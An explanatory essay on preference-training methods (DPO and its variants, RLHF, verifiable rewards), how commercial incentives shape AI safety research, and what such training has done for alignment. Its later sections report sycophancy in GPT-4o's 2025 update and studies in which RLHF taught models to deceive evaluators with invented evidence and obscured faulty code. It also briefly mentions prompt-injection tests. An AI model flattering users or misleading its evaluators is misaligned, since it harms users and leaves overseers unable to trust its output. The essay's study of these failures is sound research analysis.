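Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained eight methods from a supervised model and compared them on chat and summarisation tests. They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They concluded that, after tuning, the methods performed about as well as DPO or worse. A few still had small leads, with ORPO the best overall on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and SimPO the best on Arena-Hard with a Mistral model.

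They also tested ORPO's main selling point, that it needs no separate supervised stage. In this original form, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran the supervised stage first and then used only ORPO's penalty, it scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found one design choice that mattered, which was whether a method is pairwise or pointwise. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose preference losses depend on the difference between the scores of two replies. The other four methods in the study are pointwise, which push the score of a good reply up and the score of a bad reply down, regardless of the difference between them. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods did better as a group. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this division produced the largest gap on every measure. With the Mistral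 model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. It made no consistent difference whether the score compared the model with a reference or used ORPO's odds.

Their explanation is that some prompts get higher scores than others, whatever the reply. A pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, while such shifts don't affect a pairwise loss. This should matter most for tasks of moderate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on an easy task and too little on a very hard one, whichever loss is used. The results are consistent with this. When a 3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, all eight methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. On harder chat tasks, a model of the same size showed no clear separation between the groups.

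SimPO won 91.6% of those summary comparisons and DPO 91.2%, so SimPO can work on small models. This makes poor settings a more plausible reason for its collapse in Li's experiment, though the two studies used different tasks. The result for pairwise methods may count against KTO, which scores replies singly, but Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test it. Their pointwise methods also had full pairs to learn from, whereas someone with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can't choose a pairwise method instead.

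### Changing the pairs instead of the loss

The choice of training pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. In the earlier experiments with Tülu 2, DPO's average score varied by 9.5 points across 14 datasets.

The preferred replies don't even have to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two weak replies, as the student model in Geng and Lambert's arithmetic example apparently did. It cites earlier work by Yao and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. The models improved at knowledge puzzles and at writing biographies.

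The papers that introduced the variants contain evidence that data matters. Hong and colleagues trained a Mistral model with ORPO on UltraFeedback, and it scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with Zephyr's 10.99%. When they used a cleaned version of the same dataset and left the loss unchanged, the score rose to 12.20%, a gain more than twice as large as its lead over Zephyr. Meng and colleagues also got significantly better results from SimPO when they used a stronger reward model to choose the preferred and rejected replies.

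### Successive papers and successive gains

Papers can build on one another without their gains adding up. If ten papers each report a 3-point improvement, and each starts from the previous method and keeps its gains, the tenth method is 30 points better than the original. If all ten instead compare their own change with the original, on different models and with unequal tuning, the best of them may be hardly better than the original. In both cases, the later papers cite the earlier ones and reuse their components.

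The DPO variants are closer to the second case. They do build on earlier methods. IPO follows much of DPO's derivation, and SimPO keeps the outer form of DPO's loss. Meng and colleagues point out that IPO already had a target margin and that an older method, RRHF, already averaged log-probabilities over a reply's length. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO also adjusts for length, and that both ORPO and another variant, CPO, drop the reference model and add an imitation loss. Researchers were recombining a fairly small set of components, but the controlled comparisons found no combination that reliably beat a well-tuned DPO.

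Li sees a precedent in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial examples, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Hundreds of papers claimed to improve on the original GAN. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues tested a number of the variants under equal conditions and found that most did not significantly outperform it. According to Li, the real gains in that field came from better data and evaluation while researchers were busy adjusting the loss function. The parallel suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to alignment research. It is easy to change a loss function and publish the result. Comparing methods fairly is tedious, but it need not be expensive, since Li's whole study used about $705 worth of computing.

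The variants had aims besides higher scores. KTO lets a developer train on single judgements, and ORPO and SimPO save computing. A method with either advantage improves on DPO for people who need it, even if it only matches DPO's scores. Part of IPO's contribution was to explain how DPO can fail, which remains useful even if IPO scores no better.

The steps from the first RLHF experiments to DPO greatly widened the use of preference training or cut its cost. The later variants reduced the cost somewhat further and made the training usable with more kinds of data, but have done little to improve the measured quality of the models. Many researchers have since turned to other kinds of training.

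## How commercial usefulness affects which methods are built on

Researchers published at least 19 variants of DPO in 2024, with little measurable gain, and then many moved on to other kinds of training. Commercial usefulness could explain both. When a method improves products, companies pay to develop it, which produces tools, data and trained models that other people can use. Experiments become quicker and cheaper, so more people write papers, and those papers cite the original work. When another method begins to improve products more, the same process repeats with that method.

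Each step in this account could fail. For example, a company might keep its data secret, or researchers might choose a topic because it is interesting or cheap to study, whether or not it helps a product.

### From a better product to more papers

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading AI labs use, and quotes some of their reasons. Google said it used RLHF to improve Bard, its early competitor to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it used RLHF to make its models safer, more helpful and more aligned. Google's reason is about its product, while OpenAI's is about both its product and safety, so the labs' use of RLHF doesn't by itself show which mattered more.

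Companies also pay a lot for the method. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000. The data might arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Larger programmes cost millions of dollars, and teams probably never use some of the data they buy. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

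Company spending leads less reliably to shared tools and data. According to the textbook, the standard contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the comparisons. As of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. OpenAI and Anthropic released human comparisons in 2020 and 2022, but many newer teams use labels from AI models or download a ready-made reward model. Outside researchers have therefore benefited from the companies' spending mostly indirectly, through models they can download or pay to query.

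AI papers funded by companies are more likely to be highly cited. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may have funded researchers whose work would have been popular anyway. They funded only about 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, so most researchers who built on company-funded work were not funded by companies themselves. These figures cover AI in general and stop in 2022, before most of the literature on preference training appeared.

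### What safety researchers at AI companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best and considered how each kind of research might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

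| Category | Papers | Usefulness for products, in the view of Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Large: models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, but could be significant |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May suggest ways to make models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could be negative, by limiting what models do |
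| Honest AI | 3 | Very large |
| Safety by design | 2 | Distant, and may not suit companies' priorities |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Valuable as companies deploy more agents |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

Papers on human feedback make up 39% of the total and fit the commercial explanation well. Delaney and colleagues consider usefulness the largest benefit of techniques such as RLHF. These techniques also make a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce material that regulators may prohibit, such as advice on committing crimes.

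The category's figure of 31 combines debate and amplification with RLHF and AI feedback. Debate and amplification were too undeveloped in 2024 to improve any product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the techniques that would benefit them sooner and more reliably.

The commercial explanation fits other rows less well. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, came second even though most customers would never notice it. It may help companies recruit technical staff or comply with rules that require explainable decisions. However, Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may matter more than general commercial incentives. Honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies but had only three papers.

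The table can't show how much usefulness matters, because Delaney and colleagues made their judgements informally and could count only published company work that met their search criteria. The criteria excluded, for example, some relevant work by Google DeepMind on interactions between AI systems.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that researchers at five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help pick out the 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and model testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities.

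Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers and found that, across generative AI as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. A few famous papers can change such figures a great deal. The InstructGPT paper was missing from the data by accident, and its citations, about 13,000, would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to nearly 31,000.

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives also affect what companies avoid. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks and settings such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance, and a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own product. But the figure was only 6% for universities, which had no such products to protect. One likely reason is that outside researchers can't get the data they need on how people use these systems. Strauss and colleagues also blame a non-commercial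 cause, the field's long-standing concern with human extinction, which they think directs attention to the model itself and away from everyday use.

Commercial usefulness can even reduce the number of papers published. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research on generative AI declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back work for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold safety research that makes models more capable, because publishing it could help a competitor. Companies may therefore never have published some of the most profitable improvements to preference training, leaving no papers to cite.

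Newer counts show that the whole field has turned towards the kind of model that companies sell. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while a group of topics that includes robustness and defences against misuse rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links these changes to the growth of chat models, which brought more work on alignment training, safeguards and ways to make models misbehave.

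The commercial explanation predicts this, but the release of chatbots also gave researchers new safety problems and new models to study. Interpretability shrank only as a share, not in absolute terms. In a separate count, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026. Interpretability was still the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

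### Usefulness, cheapness and ease of measurement

A method that companies find useful often has other attractions for researchers. DPO took little compute to run on public datasets, and automated chat tests gave a score within hours. Some researchers also hoped it would make models safer. Any of these could have produced a large literature, and because DPO had all of them, it is a poor case for separating their effects.

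Interpretability and the collection of human preferences are more informative cases. Interpretability has little direct product value but has attracted a great many papers. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can do good work on it without the largest models, and that the results are easy to publish. Human preference data has obvious product value, but it is expensive and usually private. Lambert's textbook describes its collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF.

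Commercial usefulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to attract a large literature. Shared materials and experiments that need few resources seem to be the more immediate causes. Usefulness mostly has an indirect effect, by influencing which models and tools companies build and therefore what everyone else can study with few resources.

### Debate and amplification

Debate and amplification are a closer comparison, because some of the people who developed RLHF also proposed them for the same reason. When Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI, the plan was to build a first version of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2017 and led the early work on language models, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate.

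RLHF was the first of these methods to be used in a product. After the summarisation project made it look ready for use, some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which split off into a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge, and it includes debate and amplification. It had 164 papers in the conference count, and alignment training had almost three times as many.

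A technical explanation for this is simpler than commercial selection. RLHF worked on the models of 2019 and debate didn't, so researchers would probably have favoured RLHF even if neither could make money. Christiano later said that debate and similar methods were originally expected to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. That estimate was wrong by a factor of about 100.

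Debate is also harder to measure than DPO. A DPO experiment needs a fixed set of pairs and an automated test, while a debate experiment needs questions that the researchers can answer but the judge can't answer alone, and often many hours of people's time. In the recent experiments where debate made human judges more accurate, it didn't help weaker AI judges, which would have been much cheaper.

As models improve, technical limitations become a weaker reason for neglecting debate. If researchers still neglect it once it works well, that will be better evidence that commercial usefulness affects which methods they build on than anything from before 2023.

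### The move to verifiable rewards and tool use

In 2025 many researchers turned from human preferences to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check. For a mathematics problem, the reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ could simply be

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

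Developers can then train with PPO as before, or with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies the main difficulty in RLHF as working out what people want from noisy and conflicting judgements. Verifiable rewards ease that problem but make it harder to find a good reply to reward, which becomes the main difficulty. If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 replies will contain no correct answer about 98% of the time. Every reply then gets the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

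Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced large gains on problems within the model's reach. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 models in January 2025. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that one of them, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a demanding American mathematics competition during training. It was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. By March 2026, RLVR was the dominant approach to the further training of reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

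Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change through the training recipes that developers have published:

| Period | Example | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | InstructGPT | Demonstrations, reward model, reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 | Demonstrations, DPO, verifiable rewards |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, with supervised stages in between |
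| 2026 | MiMo Flash V2 | Several specialist models, which then teach a single general one |

In the 2026 recipe, developers train about six specialists in areas such as coding or mathematics. The general model then generates replies and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. This avoids training one model on everything at once, which can make it worse at one skill as it gets better at another. Preference training is still used, but it is no longer central to most new recipes.

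Researchers' interests moved in the same direction. Lambert compares the excitement of working on DPO in 2024 with that of reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. In Interconnects' *What I’ve been building*, Lambert describes fully shifting to agents when studying long conversations. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which is typical of the newer work, applies verifiable rewards to agents that use tools to research a question, and tries to make them explore those tools more widely.

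The speed of this move favours the commercial explanation. If alignment had been the main attraction of preference training, we would expect many researchers to have kept working on the problems it left unsolved, such as judging work that people can't check. Many instead adopted the method that most improved models' performance in mathematics, coding and agent tasks, the capabilities companies were also trying to sell. They kept using RLHF's objective and algorithms, so papers on verifiable rewards can cite the older work and build on its techniques even when they aren't aimed at alignment.

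Verifiable rewards also took few resources to study and were very easy to score, so commercial usefulness is again only one possible reason researchers built on them. They do have some value for alignment. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on these tasks because a model can learn to exploit them, a form of over-optimisation that had been a known problem in RLHF since 2017. But according to the statistical review, RLHF remains necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context. Those tasks include many of the cases that alignment researchers worry about most.

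### Christiano and Habryka on the effects of RLHF

Researchers who develop alignment methods may also speed up AI if commercial demand leads companies to use those methods in products. In 2023 Christiano defended the early work on RLHF against this objection. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. Much of their argument was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

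Christiano argued that RLHF laid the groundwork for harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. RLHF showed that it was practical. Debate and similar proposals also require a model to learn from an expensive judge, and researchers could hardly build them without building the simple version first. A working system would also give researchers real failures to study, when previously they could only argue about hypothetical ones.

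Christiano thought RLHF work should count as alignment research only if it came with an argument that it addressed an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that its judges can't detect. By that standard, a slightly higher score on a chat test is not alignment progress in itself.

Habryka replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it increased OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. UBS analysts estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer app before it.

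The $10 billion figure is based on several guesses. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. Perhaps a quarter of that, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well particular products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that quarter to reach $10 billion, which Habryka thought was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

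Christiano at first thought the number was absurd, but he was probably willing to accept it under such a broad definition of investment, since it was only 2–5% of the total. He and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka guessed closer to 8–16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

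The argument therefore depended on whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. Comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models partly tests this. OpenAI used supervised training to make text-davinci-002 imitate good replies, including outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It then used PPO and a reward model for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. On this view, training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF, and ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become.

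This test has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, such as the pretraining data. And text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison can measure how much reinforcement learning added but not how much the ratings helped.

Habryka's best evidence was the chatbot Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in February 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened users. Relying on outsiders' guesses that Microsoft had not used RLHF, he argued that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Comparisons of average quality would not show this difference, because a single terrible reply can embarrass a company even if the rest are good.

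But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the model. One participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Bing's chatbot kept repeating itself and earlier models without RLHF didn't. Another pointed out that the chatbot read web pages while answering, so users could plant text online to provoke bad replies. The episode is good evidence that companies need some dependable way to prevent bad replies, but weak evidence that only RLHF could have provided one.

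Christiano also replied that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and argued that the team would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wanted evidence from people with no connection to the original research. Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and Anthropic, the only other lab that Habryka knew had set up RLHF, employed many of the same people.

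Later adoption can't provide that evidence, because by the time Google and Meta were both using RLHF in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed instructions and ChatGPT had shown how much money a chatbot could make. How quickly competitors adopted the method does suggest that it would have been discovered soon anyway. But a delay of a year or two could still have mattered, and Christiano agreed that most research mainly makes things happen sooner.

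If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, its developers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for the groundwork. Christiano thought starting early was still worthwhile because it let alignment researchers move on to the next problem before RLHF had much commercial value. But debate did not work on the models of the time, which weakens this defence. Christiano considered debate's failure the strongest argument that the work didn't have much impact, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked better with small models.

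Developers' later choices partly support both sides of the dispute over ChatGPT. Lambert and Timbers describe how Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. Meta used a reward model to pick the best reply from several, trained the main model to imitate the chosen replies, and then applied DPO. It repeated this for six rounds, with no reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Christiano was evidently right that a competitive chatbot didn't need PPO. But at every stage Meta still relied on judgements of which replies were better, as Habryka's argument would predict.

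The record since 2023 gives less support to the idea that RLHF was groundwork for later alignment methods. Other researchers have widely reused its objective and algorithms, but mostly for mathematics, coding and tool use. The methods that Christiano and Irving hoped to reach through RLHF have received much less attention.

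## What preference training has done for alignment

Preference training counts as alignment progress if it makes models behave better at a given level of capability, including when their judges are easily misled. A chatbot that stops agreeing with people who misdiagnose themselves meets this standard, even if its medical knowledge hasn't improved and some of those people preferred the old version.

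Misleading situations matter because judges supply both the training signal and much of the evidence that training worked. A model that has learned to exploit its judges' mistakes will also do well in any later test with similar judges. Most studies of preference training report averages, so they provide little evidence about the rare failures that matter most under the stricter standard in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*.

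### Gains at the same level of capability

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's further training. In Google's study, training on AI labels raised the share of harmless replies from 64% to 88%. DPO raised the largest Tülu 2 model's score on a chat test but slightly lowered its average on other tests, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged the chat test, which weakens this result. InstructGPT made things up roughly half as often as GPT-3, although it had learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons.

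Independent tests of finished models also show large differences in safety between models of similar ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful, multi-step task a model completes. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in what it reads. The table compares some of the results with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

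| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 33.2% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 44.0% | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Nova Pro | 46.9% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B did equally well on science, but Mixtral completed far more of the harmful tasks. Across all 18 models with scores on both GPQA and AgentHarm, the rank correlation is only about 0.1. Most of the variation in AgentHarm scores must therefore come from something other than general knowledge, most plausibly developers' training choices.

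The same figures show that such gains can be narrow. Claude 3 Haiku was no better than Mixtral at resisting planted instructions. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored half as high as the older Llama 3.1 on AgentHarm, so safety can fall from one version to the next. One weakness of AgentHarm is that a model that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The best score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models at science.

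*Beyond the Leaderboard* likewise reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability more than general capability improvements would predict. That is progress by the standard used here, though safety fine-tuning doesn't have to involve preferences.

Further training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in models with only pretraining. A chatbot may therefore make fewer false statements but give users a poorer idea of which statements to doubt.

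### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to score agreement higher.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

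The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and so made the problem worse.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but the tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A small trial with users, which relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, suggested people liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and trusted the users' response. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

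Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit. RLHF's ideal model multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Take a user who has stated a false belief. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average multipliers for replies that agree and replies that correct the user. After training, the probability of agreeing is

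$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 1.2, every correction scores 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If corrections score 0.2 higher instead, the rate falls to about 5%. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the reward favours.

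The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Its direction depends on how strong people's preferences are as well as how often they favour agreement, so a few errors that nearly everyone notices can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if 55% of people choose the agreeing reply in nine out of ten such pairs, but 95% choose the correction in the tenth, the average reward under the Bradley–Terry model slightly favours correction.

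Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it for each question, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts, with a larger effect when there were more replies to pick from, and reduced it on the rest. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it came from.

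Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are judgements of this kind, which may partly explain why they caused trouble. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would return the rate to 30%. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

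### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

A model could also raise its reward by making wrong answers harder to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on public votes from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five hired evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

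In a second task, a different model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The model scored 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. These tests replaced a learned reward and stood in for the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
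|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

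A later check of the code casts doubt on much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained was given a version of the passage cut so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from it. It could hardly have learned to be correct, and the easiest way to get a higher reward was to be persuasive.

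Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They supplied the missing text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the way it answered, as well as on the missing text.

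The critique reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has shown how much that affected the results. The original study's first author replied that withholding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Withholding it is a fair model of some real supervision, but the paper didn't mention the choice and presented its setup as ordinary RLHF.

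On this evidence, RLHF can teach a model to mislead its judges when they lack the information to check its answers. The experiments don't establish that it usually does so when the judges have that information. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and has caused problems in real products, but note that those products were trained on users' reactions, not hired annotators' judgements.

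### Which problems better preference training could fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the known problems of RLHF by whether better versions of the method could solve them. It classifies 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Developers could reduce the fundamental problems within RLHF but could overcome them only by using something else.

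One fundamental problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much better one reply is. Suppose a judge always rates reply A at 1. Reply B is worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The judge will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though B's ratings average 4. More comparisons would only make the reward model more likely to incorrectly rank A above B.

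The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems helps in interpreting the dispute over misled evaluators. Casper and colleagues class evaluators' lack of information as tractable and their capacity to be misled as fundamental. Wen and colleagues thought they had found the fundamental problem, but in the experiment that Chandna and colleagues reran, much of the problem appears to be evaluators' lack of information.

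Several problems on the 2023 list have become less serious:

| Problem | View in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning is unstable and hard to tune | Tractable | Reduced: DPO avoids it, though sometimes with worse results |
| The reward model goes out of date as the main model changes | Tractable | Reduced: a language model can score new replies directly |
| Judges favour replies that flatter them | Tractable | Still common, as GPT-4o showed |
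| Good human judgements are expensive | Fundamental | Much reduced where AI models can supply the labels |
| Models exploit errors in the reward | Fundamental | Reduced where a program can check the answer |
| People can't judge difficult work | Fundamental | Partly reduced: debate has helped people judge more accurately, with mixed results for weaker AI judges |
| One reward can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Little changed in the standard methods |

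The improvements on fundamental problems came mostly from replacing part of RLHF, as the classification implies. AI labels replace the human judge, and verifiable rewards replace the reward model, though only training on AI labels is still preference training. Sycophancy was supposed to be tractable, and there are plausible ways to reduce it, but two years later a sycophantic model passed the launch checks at OpenAI, which had developed InstructGPT.

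### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. To find out which safety benchmarks make this easy, they checked how closely each one's ranking of 26 chat models matched the ranking by their capabilities score. That score is the weighted combination of 12 capability tests that captures the most variation between models, about 71%.

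A correlation of 100% means that models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
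| MT-Bench | Gives replies that a model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives replies that the public prefers | 62.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

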